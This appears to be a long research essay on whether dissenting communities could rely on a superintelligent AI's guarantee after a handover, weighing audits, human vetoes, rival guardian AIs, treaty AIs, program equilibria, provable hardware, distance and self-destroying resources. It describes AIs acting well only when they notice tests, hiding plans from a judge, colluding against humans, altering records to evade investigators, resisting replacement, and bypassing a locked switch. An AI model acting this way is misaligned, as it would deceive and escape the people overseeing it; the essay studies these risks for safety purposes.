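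Under some generous assumptions, we can put a rough limit on how far the audit understates misbehaviour. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it notices a test, the tools detect every such case, and the other 57% of conversations are typical of ordinary use. The true rate of misbehaviour would then be about 1.75 times (1/0.57) the measured rate, which is a tolerable error for a chatbot. But if a guarantor noticed 99% of its tests, the true rate could be a hundred times the measured one, and if it noticed all of them, dissenters would learn nothing from the audit about how it behaved at other times.

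Overall, Anthropic still judges its models fairly favourably. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model got the best scores so far on the company's audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, but acknowledges that the testing has limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Three weeks earlier, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised this rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. A company can thus lose confidence in its models by learning more about what they have done, even if the models themselves have not changed.

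Outsiders have little basis for checking such a rating. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release, but it studied whether the model could speed up AI research. METR states in its summary, which Anthropic had a chance to review and edit, that it does not attempt to assess the model's alignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low, but describes Anthropic's risk ratings in general as "a function of vibes". Dissenters would need much more than this before an irreversible handover. They would want outside inspectors with months of access and the specific task of finding out whether the AI would keep its promise.

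### A final human veto

If every other check has gone well, one person could still make the final decision. Yudkowsky imagined this Last Judge as someone tolerant and broad-minded who would see the AI's predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. He thought a Last Judge might turn out to be unnecessary and would be difficult to set up safely. He would also let the programmers stop the AI before it starts for good, but not adjust the outcome to their taste.

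The veto protects against an honest AI that has gone wrong. If the predicted future contained no enclave, or one in which parents could torture their children, the Judge could reject it and humanity would be no worse off than before. The veto is much weaker against a dishonest AI, because the Judge sees only the AI's prediction of the future. An AI that planned to seize the enclave after 300 years could leave that out of the prediction.

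A single yes or no also protects a small minority poorly, because the Judge has to approve or reject the whole future at once. A reasonable Judge might well approve a future that promised billions of people wonderful lives but gave the enclave half the electricity it needed. The dissenters could ask for their own Judge, who would look only at the enclave. But then one person could block everyone else's future over the terms offered to one million people, so the rest of humanity would probably insist that a "no" could only send the guarantee back for revision.

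The number of attempts matters as well. Yudkowsky would allow about three if the first outcome proved unacceptable, and thought that anyone flipping through sixteen solutions in search of a good one had misunderstood the problem. He was partly concerned that programmers would pick a future to suit themselves, but a limit also makes it less likely that an unfaithful AI passes by chance. If every version of the AI were unfaithful and each had a 20% chance of satisfying the Judge, the chance that at least one would pass is 49% with three attempts and 97% with sixteen. Builders who keep retraining an AI until it passes the dissenters' tests create the same risk, so they should have to report every failure along with the final pass.

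### Watching from inside the enclave

After the handover, residents of the enclave can check very little beyond what happens within their own borders, so the founders should write the guarantee in terms that residents can measure. Residents can use a meter to check whether 10 gigawatts are arriving, but they couldn't tell whether the enclave was getting "a fair share" of what the AI controls.

The right to leave is harder to check, because dissenters would need to know what happens to people after they leave. If a woman leaves and writes home that she is happy, her letter reaches her family through the AI. She and her family could agree on a secret word beforehand, but an AI able to read her memories would know it. Visits in both directions would be better evidence, although the AI would still decide what visitors saw. If the AI had moved all the residents into a simulation, even their own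 meters would show whatever it chose.

Still, good conduct after the handover is in one way better evidence than good conduct before it. Beforehand, an unfaithful AI has a strong reason to behave well, because humans could still stop it. Afterwards, it gains nothing by waiting, unless it suspects that the handover is another test. If the residents begin 92% confident that the AI is faithful, and think an unfaithful one would have a 5% chance of openly breaking its promise each year, they should be 99.3% confident after 50 years without an open breach. But they would have learned little about whether the AI will change its mind when better technology makes their electricity more valuable, or slowly come to read the guarantee differently.

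Residents who detect a breach can't punish or replace the AI, but checking could still help them a lot if the AI is faithful and has made a mistake. For example, it may have miscalculated how much heating the enclave needs or overlooked a village cut off by a landslide, and residents could alert it. The founders could have the AI promise in advance to receive complaints, answer them in words that residents understand, and restore the previous arrangements while it considers them. A faithful AI would make fewer lasting errors under this procedure, though an unfaithful one could ignore it.

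An early warning that the AI was unfaithful would at best give people time to adapt. If the electricity supply began to fall by 2% a year, they could insulate their houses, save power for the hospitals, or leave while the AI still offered them somewhere to go. A sudden seizure would give them no time to do this. Some residents might reasonably prefer not to know about a danger they could not prevent.

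Residents would also need to react carefully to alarms, because most could be false. Suppose the chance of a breach is one in a thousand each year, and their monitoring system catches every breach but also gives a false alarm in one of every hundred years without a breach. About ten out of every eleven alarms would then be false. If the residents had vowed to wreck their own generators at the first alarm, they would most likely do so when their guarantor had kept its word.

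## Sharing enforcement among several AIs

Residents who detect a breach can't punish the AI. But if several AIs of similar strength remained after the handover, one could defend the enclave against another. Here, a *guardian* is any AI powerful enough to help enforce the guarantee.

Adding guardian AIs would not automatically give the residents more say. Dissenters need to know which guardian could stop a breach, what would happen if the guardians disagreed, and whether the residents could refuse a change.

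### What outside guarantors did in civil wars

Rebels who make peace are in a similar position to dissenters before the handover, because they have to give up their weapons and the government can then break its promises. The political scientist Barbara Walter studied this problem in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), which covers wars from 1940 to 1990. Negotiators settled 55% of the wars between states but only 20% of the civil wars. In her data, peace talks in civil wars always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed if nobody did.

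Zimbabwe, then called Rhodesia, was one of the successes. Under the 1979 agreement, Britain sent a governor to run the country until elections. Commonwealth soldiers monitored the ceasefire while the guerrillas gathered in camps where the Rhodesian army could easily have attacked them.

Walter thought people would believe an outsider's guarantee only if the outsider had its own interest in keeping it, had enough force to punish either side, and could show it was willing to use that force. Rwanda shows what can happen when these conditions aren't met. A United Nations force of about 2,500 supported the 1993 peace agreement, but soon after the genocide began in April 1994, the Security Council voted to cut it to 270.

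Walter's "always" is based on a small number of settlements, and outsiders may prefer to guarantee agreements that would have lasted anyway. Virginia Page Fortna tested this second possibility in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004). She found that peacekeepers tended to go where peace was harder to keep, and that peace still lasted longer where they went. In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied what former enemies can do for themselves. Across 38 settlements, they found that peace lasted longer when the two sides shared more kinds of power, such as seats in government and command of the army.

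Dissenters would therefore do best to have a third party and also keep some power of their own. But their position is harder than that of the sides in a civil war. Britain had an army before the talks on Zimbabwe began and could leave once the country had a government. With a singleton, there is no outside power to bring in, so a second guardian would have to exist before the handover and stay strong for as long as the enclave lasted.

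### Two watchmen, or one divided into parts

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sketches alternatives to a single peacekeeping AI. If the United States and China couldn't both trust one system, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American one oversaw everyone else.

Suppose the enclave is in Canada. The Chinese watchman would protect it from the Canadian and American governments. If the Chinese watchman itself tried to take the electricity, the residents would have no veto. Only the American watchman could stop the Chinese one, and only if it was strong enough and free to act outside its own region.

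Neyman leaves open what happens when the watchmen disagree. In his example, the American watchman wants to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the Chinese watchman wants to stop the American one from intervening. If one watchman wanted the enclave's electricity and the other objected, a deadlock would let the enclave keep it. But if invaders had already crossed the border, a deadlock over whether to rescue the enclave would be disastrous.

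Neyman also considers dividing one night watchman into parts, like the branches of the American government. One system would decide what to do, a second would check that the decision was within the watchman's duties, and a third would carry it out. The checking system could forbid a seizure, but the acting system would have all the weapons and machines and could ignore the ban. To enforce it, the checking system would have to control something the acting system needed, such as its power supply. If the two then disagreed, the watchman would do nothing. This deadlock would protect the enclave from a seizure by the watchman but not from an invader, and the residents would still have no veto.

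In another variant, one AI guards against biological threats, another prevents the use of unsafe AIs, and a third negotiates between countries. This division of labour adds no check, because each AI is the only enforcer for its own task. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one failed would be about 3%.

A commenter on Neyman's post preferred to give each AI a separate territory and let people choose where to live. Dissenters who feared one AI could then escape to territory run by another, but they would have to leave their 10 gigawatts behind.

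### Acting only by consensus

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments handing power to AIs could require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to agree on a plan. The models would have somewhat different values, so none could easily promote its own narrow aims. Human and AI investigators would check that they weren't colluding. Any one model could stop a seizure of the enclave, provided the others couldn't act without its agreement.

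The essay has no rule for a deadlock. If all three guardians must agree before any of them acts, one refusal also prevents a rescue. The founders could require consensus only for changes to the guarantee and let any guardian enforce the existing terms alone. But a guardian might then try to enter the enclave on the pretext of enforcing the right to leave, so the others would need permission to turn it back.

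The residents would have no vote under this proposal, and Bentham's Bulldog argues against human vetoes in general. Dissenters would depend on at least one AI objecting on their behalf. But Bentham's Bulldog also hopes that AIs good at philosophy will reach the right answers to moral questions. If all three reached the right answer, and it was to give the power to digital beneficiaries, none would object. Dissenters gain less from having several AIs the more reliably those AIs' moral views converge.

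Having several AIs might still help humans take power back. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to include a legal process for doing so. A single AI could ignore that process, but if one of three did so, the other two could enforce it.

### One objection or two approvals

**Example – Two border changes**

*This case is invented.*

Three equally strong guardians from different developers protect the enclave of one million dissenters. An outside company asks them to move the border to give it a strip of land with a 2-gigawatt power station. In the same year, a river floods a village, and its residents ask the guardians to move the border outwards so they can rebuild on higher ground. The guardians should refuse the company and help the village. Each guardian has a 20% chance of getting each decision wrong, independently of the others.

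| Outcome | Any one guardian can block a change | Two of the three can approve it |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loses the strip | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| The enclave loses the strip after the company has won over one guardian | 4% | 36% |
| The village cannot move | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| The village cannot move because one guardian refuses every change and the others may err | 100% | 36% |

Letting any guardian block a change protects the power station much better, but it leaves the village stranded almost half the time. The founders could use both rules. One objection would stop any change that took something from the enclave, and two approvals would be enough for a change the residents had asked for.

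Neither rule gives the residents a veto of their own. The founders could add one by requiring the residents' consent to every border change, but a guardian would still have to enforce their refusal.

A guardian could also sell its veto. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any member of parliament could block a whole session's laws, and in the eighteenth century foreign powers paid members to do so. A guardian might drop its objection to the loss of the strip in return for control of another star system.

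A veto needs force behind it too. If two guardians ignored the third one's objection, the third would have to hold them both off, or at least make them lose more than a 2-gigawatt power station is worth.

### Replacing rivals with a treaty AI

Rival guardians might prefer to build a new AI to enforce their agreement. This happens in one ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The American Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 secretly agree to support each other's interests against humans. The two countries then end an arms race by replacing both AIs with Consensus-1, which the AIs design together. Consensus-1 inherits their aims, though people believe it wants both countries to flourish. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

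The scenario also describes how sides that don't trust each other could carry out such a replacement. Each side gradually installs the new AI on its own machines while the other side watches. If one side backs out when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that already run the new AI, as well as all of its rival's machines.

If strength depends only on the number of machines and each side starts with 100, the side that backs out at that point has 70 machines against 130. The method can also be applied to unequal sides. Suppose the side that backs out began with k times as many machines as its rival and has replaced a share x of them. Its enemies outnumber it when

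k(1 − x) < kx + 1, or x > (k − 1)/(2k).

A side that starts three times as strong can no longer win by numbers once it has replaced more than a third of its machines, and no side can after replacing half, however strong it was at first. In principle, even dissenters facing a vastly stronger old AI would be safe from it after the halfway point. But until then the old AI could stop at any time, and the dissenters would need a way to check the new AI's design and make sure the old one had not hidden any machines.

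In *AI 2027*, once the replacement is complete, only Consensus-1 can stop a breach, including its own. Deadlock is impossible because Consensus-1 is the only decision-maker, and an enclave named in the treaty gets a new protector but no veto. People grow more confident every week that nothing goes wrong, but Consensus-1 is waiting because its chance of success keeps rising. Good conduct after a handover is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness if the AI is still gaining strength.

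*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario developed with the AI Futures Project, has its own Consensus-1 and a better outcome. Two AIs hostile to humans, Agent-4 and Deep-2, build up weapons and then bargain with Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States. They leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of space, with 50% for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4, and 25% for Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 enforces the division impartially.

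The Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes learn too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed them. The commentary says the AIs could trust Consensus-1 because they had designed it, but human leaders were too easily tricked to get credible commitments from the AIs. Dissenters would be in the same position as those leaders unless an AI loyal to the dissenters helped with the design.

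Neither scenario is evidence that such a treaty would work. The later one takes the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and its author doesn't know whether needing it again reflects something about reality or only a lack of imagination. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the deal between the American and Chinese AIs implausible because they are so unequal in power and would struggle to negotiate. Gatlen also expects advanced AIs to worry that their successors won't share their values, which would give them a reason to refuse replacement.

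### Programs that read each other

Guardians that could read each other's code might be able to make a deal without a treaty AI. Game theorists study this possibility with the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) explains that Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one of them switches to a different program, that player gets at most 1, so the players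 can cooperate in a single round without an outside enforcer.

This equilibrium is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the programs would defect if one of them contained an extra comment that didn't affect how it ran.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots might seem likely to get stuck, each waiting for the other. But Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an AI to prove its successor trustworthy, helps them here:

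1. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will.
2. So if there is a proof that both will cooperate, both will.
3. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and with enough time to search, both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Programs can also simulate each other. Oesterheld proposes one that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent would do against it. If that probability is 5% and two such programs face each other, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies such programs, which respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

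Two guardians could use such programs to protect an enclave. Each would leave the enclave alone and share new technology with the other as long as it could prove that the other was doing the same. If one rewrote its code to let it seize the enclave's electricity, it would lose the other's cooperation before it took any. If they couldn't find the proofs they needed, they would go back to being rivals, and the enclave would have whatever protection that rivalry gave it. The residents couldn't veto what the guardians agreed to, and the guardians could use the same method to commit to dividing the enclave's electricity between them.

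Dissenters can't take part directly, because they aren't programs that an AI can read line by line, and they couldn't check a superintelligence's code. They also have nothing important to withhold. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore takes advantage of opponents that cooperate with everyone. Residents who couldn't hurt the AI, whatever it did to them, would be in much the same position.

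Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player more than the worst its opponent can impose on it. Whatever the residents do, the AI can get at least what it would get by seizing their 10 gigawatts. No program equilibrium can therefore give it less than that, unless the dissenters have an AI of their own that could punish it for a seizure.

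### A guardian that answers only to the enclave

If the dissenters had their own AI as a guardian, they could have another AI's code examined, make conditional promises, and stop cooperating if the other side broke its word. A strong enough guardian could also stop a breach by force. If it and the AI outside deadlocked, the border would stay where it was. Of these designs, this one comes closest to giving the residents a veto, because their guardian would refuse any change they refused.

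The guardian might be too weak to enforce that refusal, since it would share 10 gigawatts with one million people while the AI outside could use much of a star's output. But it could deter a seizure without being able to win a war, as long as the AI would lose more than the power was worth, which in the earlier example was a hundred years of the AI's gain.

A guardian that could do so much damage would also be dangerous to everyone else. The enclave's leaders might use it to extort land from their neighbours, or it might have harmful aims of its own. If there were 100 enclaves, and each guardian had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking its neighbours in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be nearly 10%.

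Neyman's night watchman would audit any rival it did not block, and a guardian willing to fight the watchman to defend the enclave would presumably fail. Even if it passed, the watchman would have learned from the audit how to defeat it. Other guardians could instead do the audit and check only whether the enclave's guardian could attack beyond the border. But a weapon that can destroy invading machines can often be used to attack other territory too.

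The residents would also need protection from the AI guarding their enclave, since it could lock them in as easily as a local ruler could. The AI outside could get them out, and the guardian could stop that AI from taking the enclave's electricity while it was inside. Each AI would protect the residents from the other, as long as neither could win outright and they made no deal at the residents' expense.

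### How several guardians could become one

Guardians from different developers might still have the same flaws. If the three in the border example always made the same mistakes, the enclave would lose its power station 20% of the time under either voting rule. Rival companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so some shared mistakes seem likely.

Even guardians with different flaws could agree to divide the enclave's electricity among themselves, and it may be hard to keep them from communicating. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another during an evaluation had exchanged messages.

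Investigators might also fail to discover which guardian was dishonest. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, isolating the copies involved to prevent collusion. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, though the president still orders Agent-4's shutdown.

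AI guardians that fear one another would have some reason not to collude. If one broke its promise to the dissenters, the others would be close enough to see it and would have a reason to doubt its promises to them. As with observers from other civilisations, this deterrent would be weaker if the AIs could inspect each other directly.

Guardians could also merge. In the same scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI Deep-1 combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single organisation so that neither can betray the other. Human decisions further reduce the number of independent AIs. Two American companies merge and keep only one main model, and the president then has most of a third company's computing power sold to the merged company. The three developers become one main project within a year, for commercial and military reasons unrelated to any enclave. The founders could forbid mergers,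 but the guardians themselves would have to enforce that rule.

Small differences in growth could have the same effect. If two guardians start equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9%, the faster one will be about 2.5 times as strong after 100 years and 96 times as strong after 500. The scenario's author thinks each AI's best policy is to cooperate while that is useful and to defect once it can seize power alone. Guardians could agree to share every improvement so that none pulled ahead, but they would have to watch one another constantly.

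A commenter on Neyman's post imagined a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers, backed by the major powers, and expected those powers to be tempted to evade it and seek dominance. The commenter doubted the council would be stable in the long term, but thought it could lead to something more robust. Dissenters would need to get their guarantee written into whatever replaced the council, while the guardians still had reason to bargain.

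## Limits set by proofs, hardware and distance

Even several guardians would protect the enclave only as long as they wanted to, but some limits don't depend on what anyone wants. No AI can prove a false statement or, as far as anyone knows, send an order faster than light. If taking the enclave's electricity required something impossible, the dissenters would not have to trust the AI.

### Machines that refuse to run without a proof

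In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building limits of this kind into software and hardware. Their proposal relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even if it is very hard to find. Finding one may take a superintelligence, but a checker for Metamath, a system of formal mathematics, needs only 300 lines of code. People who understand the checker and the rule don't have to understand the AI that found the proof.

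The proposal works in layers:

1. Humans, with help from AIs, write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do.
2. An AI writes a program together with a proof that running it will satisfy the specification. The result is *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis.
3. *Provably compliant hardware* checks the proof and refuses to run any program that lacks a valid one.
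4. *Provable contracts* extend the check to devices such as drones and DNA synthesis machines. Secure hardware compares each action with a rule before the device can carry it out.
5. *Provable meta-contracts* control changes to the other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

With a provable contract, the dissenters would not have to work out how to punish the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro write that a system complies with such a contract because it physically cannot do otherwise, not because a court could punish it.

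The AI itself would probably have to be rewritten before it could be verified. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks, which today's leading models use, to be too messy to verify, so they want other AIs to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned its method into a short program, and a verification language called Dafny proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. Governing a territory is much harder to specify and rewrite as code.

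Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that sequence. The argument is sound for a fully described computer but much weaker for an enclave with rivers, cables and a million people, because nobody has a full description of those.

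### A proof about a model

Andrew Dickson's main objection in 2024 was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and an engineer has to assume that the symbols match the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to look for design errors in the landing computer, but they had no proof that a transistor wouldn't fail or that the spacecraft would land safely. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine is the one the proof describes. Residents could have a flawless proof about a power switch, while the switch actually installed has an extra wire that the proof doesn't cover.

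A safety proof based on current physics might also become irrelevant if physics is revised. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, as doubting that "provably safe" AI is feasible, partly for this reason.

Nora Ammann defends a related family of proposals in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be imprecise and still correct. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct if the real figure is 31. For the enclave, a useful model would only have to show that the power supply can't fall below, say, 9 gigawatts under any conditions the model allows for.

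Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup when they diverge. The proof then only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the complicated system will stay in a state the backup can recover from. An AI managing the enclave's grid might have to show every minute that the residents' own generators could still take over.

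This is a good answer for power grids, which Ammann lists among the suitable uses. She thinks the approach suits well-understood systems, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She also limits it to AIs that can't discover and exploit new physical principles. A singleton that has been doing research for centuries could easily be outside that limit, so the answer doesn't lessen Goertzel's worry.

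In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but that many papers substantially over-claim. A commenter on Ammann's essay complains that advocates talk about narrow, closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. The commenter calls the work vaporware and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter replies that the main papers were less than two years old and that funded projects would soon test them.

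Ammann reports that by early 2025 language models' success rate at proving the problems in miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. She expects AI to help build the models of the world too. Faster proving reduces the work needed for the second layer of the scheme, but it doesn't help anyone check whether the switch has an extra wire.

### Which promises a machine could check

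The founders would also have to write the guarantee in terms that a device can test. Some clauses translate fairly well and others hardly at all.

| Part of the guarantee | A rule that hardware could check | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The border meter averages at least 10 gigawatts every hour | A false meter, or a population that has doubled |
| Borders | A machine shuts down inside these coordinates unless residents have signed a permit | Machines built without the rule |
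| Amendments | A change takes effect only with valid signatures from 90% of residents | Threats, lies and stolen keys |
| Right to leave | The gate opens for any resident who asks | A resident whose family has hidden the gate's existence from her |
| No harm | Indoor temperature stays above 15°C, and so on through a list | Every harm that nobody put on the list |
| Free consent | The resident signed, and signed again a year later | Whether a superintelligence talked her into it |

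Tegmark and Omohundro concede that nobody yet knows how to specify "Don't harm humans". They still think the work is worth starting, because rules about computer security are much easier to state and would prevent a lot of damage. The last row may be the hardest. Another commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI isn't exploiting it, and nobody in the discussion offers a method.

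The founders could forbid more than they need to, as Ammann does when she suggests that a DNA machine could reject any virus whose proteins might help it enter a human cell, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies. The equivalent rule for harm would keep all the AI's machines out of the enclave. Hardware could check that rule, and the rule would prevent many harms that nobody has thought of. It would also stop the AI from rescuing a beaten child or opening a gate that a local ruler had locked.

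### A key to the power supply

**Example – The locked switch**

*This case is invented.*

A power station just outside the enclave produces 10 gigawatts. A switch beside it can send the electricity to the residents or to a data centre. The switch moves only on a command signed with a secret key that the residents hold. The key is a random string of 256 bits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. An AI that tried a trillion trillion keys per second would need about 2 × 10⁴⁵ years, on average, to find the right one.

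The AI doesn't try to override the switch. It spends four months building a second power line from the station to the data centre, bypassing the switch. The enclave loses power even though the switch is still in its original position and has never accepted an unauthorised command.

The designers' proofs about the switch still hold, but the lock limits only one device, and the residents needed a limit on everything else that could carry electricity. If building the new line takes as much energy as the enclave uses in 30 days, the AI recovers that energy a month after finishing, so the lock imposes only a small, one-time loss.

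Forging the signature might also be easier than guessing the key, because common signature schemes depend on mathematical problems that are believed, but not proved, to be hard. Or the AI could get the key from whoever holds it. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AIs may persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and that small groups with a lot of power become targets. The founders could split the key so that signing requires any 600 of 1,000 keyholders. Bribing one of them would then not be enough, but the residents would take longer to approve an urgent repair.

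The lock still has some value. It stops human thieves, and it stops a faithful AI from diverting the power through a software fault. It also makes it harder for an AI to act quietly on a reinterpretation. An AI that has come to read "harm" narrowly can't move the switch with a clever argument. It has to build something, and residents who can see the station would have four months to object or prepare. Moving the station inside the border would force the AI to cross the border to reach it. But if the station runs on sunlight, the AI could put its own panels between the station and the Sun without touching the switch or crossing the border.

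A stronger version would lock every machine that could build a power line. Tegmark and Omohundro want chip factories and their supply chains under provable control early on, so that the rules also bind new hardware. Before the handover, when people still own the factories, this could greatly restrain an AI. Afterwards it would work only if every such machine were locked, because a single unlocked workshop whose numbers doubled every month would become more than a billion workshops in two and a half years.

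Tegmark and Omohundro describe another mechanism that might give the residents some leverage. Chips could require a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. If the tokens expired quickly, whoever issued them could shut the chips down by withholding new ones. If the residents were the issuers, the AI would still need tokens from them after the handover. But while it was receiving tokens, it could build chips that didn't need any. The rest of humanity would also have to accept that one million people could switch off the system everyone else relied on.

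### A hundred light-years away

Distance imposes a delay that no technology can remove. If the enclave is 100 light-years from the AI, an order to seize it takes at least a century to arrive. The residents get no warning during that time, because news of the AI's decision can't travel faster than the order.

The delay protects the enclave only if no force nearby is ready to act. A guarantor that keeps the peace 100 light-years away needs machines there already, with enough force to stop an invasion and enough judgement to act without asking. Those machines need no order to seize the enclave. If they run the same AI as the guarantor, they may reach the same new reading of "persons" at about the same time, by considering the same arguments.

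The dissenters could ask for a settlement with no enforcer in it. They would then have no protection from a local tyrant or from other settlers, and anyone who wanted to leave would face a journey longer than a lifetime. The AI could also still send a force, and distance would discourage it mainly if it were impatient. At half the speed of light, a force would take 200 years to reach a settlement 100 light years away. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 would value the prize at 13% of what it would be worth immediately, while one with a factor of 0.9999 would value it at 98%.

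The dissenters would also have to reach any distant refuge. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could carry out as much surveillance as it needed, because its loyal AIs would far outnumber everyone else. It might have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since people who escaped could build a civilisation that eventually threatened it. The institution could relax this ban once it had sent out its own settlers and controlled all the resources within reach. Dissenters who left after that would have nowhere to settle that the AI didn't already own.

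Communities that refuse the verdict also could not count on the AI's distant branches growing more tolerant. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that error correction would keep values the same across separate settlements, even ones too far apart to communicate. If two branches had developed different methods by the time they met, they could settle the differences with a procedure stored from the start.

A ship that left before the handover would avoid the ban, but the AI could still catch it. Suppose the ship travels at a tenth of the speed of light, and 20 years after it leaves, the AI sends a probe after it at half the speed of light. The probe catches up five years later, when the ship has covered 2.5 light-years and hasn't yet reached the nearest star beyond the Sun.

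The expansion of the universe could eventually turn a delay into a permanent barrier. Because the expansion is accelerating, light sent today will never reach places beyond a certain distance, called the *cosmic event horizon*. An enclave beyond it could receive no orders, fleets or news from the AI. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies will be reachable. The AI could still reach an enclave in its own group of galaxies.

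To use this barrier, dissenters would have to settle in a distant galaxy before the AI did and keep it out until the expansion separated them. If they relied on the guarantee in the meantime, it would have to last for most of those 150 billion years. For an even chance of that, its annual risk of failure would have to be below about one in 216 billion. The barrier would also stop rescuers from reaching anyone left in the AI's group of galaxies. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution that dominated its group when the isolation began would never face outside interference again.

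### Resources that destroy themselves

If the residents can't put their electricity out of reach, they could make it worthless to anyone who takes it. Secure chips already protect information in a similar way by erasing their secret keys when they detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest physical versions, such as stores that destroy dangerous chemicals during a break-in and fuses that disable hardware. They expect these devices to make attacks less rewarding. The enclave's generators could have fuses that burn out the windings when a machine crosses the border without permission.

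Residents might lose their nerve if they had to wreck the generators themselves, and an automatic fuse removes that risk. The fuse deters the AI only if the AI knows about it and can't disarm it in time. An AI that had centuries to study the design, or that had supplied the parts, would probably find a way to disarm it. Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that sensors can detect every physically possible attack, but they present this as a research problem.

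The fuse also has to destroy what the AI wants. Burning out a solar plant's generators leaves the sunlight and the land, so the AI would only have to replace the equipment, which may not be enough to deter it. Fuel is a better candidate, because the residents could burn or scatter a stockpile that the AI couldn't easily replace. But an AI that wanted to end the enclave for the sake of its children or its wild animals would not mind losing the fuel. It might even set off the device on purpose and then rescue the residents from the cold.

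Anyone else who could trigger the fuse would have the same power over the residents. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that such devices could let an attacker deny people the use of their own hardware. A single resident with a grudge might do this. The residents could also lose their power supply by mistake. With 1,000 sensors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per year, this would more likely than not happen within a thousand years. The founders could require several sensors to agree, but then the AI could stop the device from firing by blinding a few of them.

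The residents could limit the damage by leaving part of the supply without a fuse. With 1 gigawatt set aside, each person would keep a kilowatt for heat, light and water after the other 9 gigawatts had gone. The AI could then seize the unprotected gigawatt, but that would be only a tenth of the original supply. The sensors would still respond to any machine that crossed the border without permission. If a local ruler locked the gates and refused to sign a permit, the AI could not enter to free the residents without destroying most of their electricity supply.
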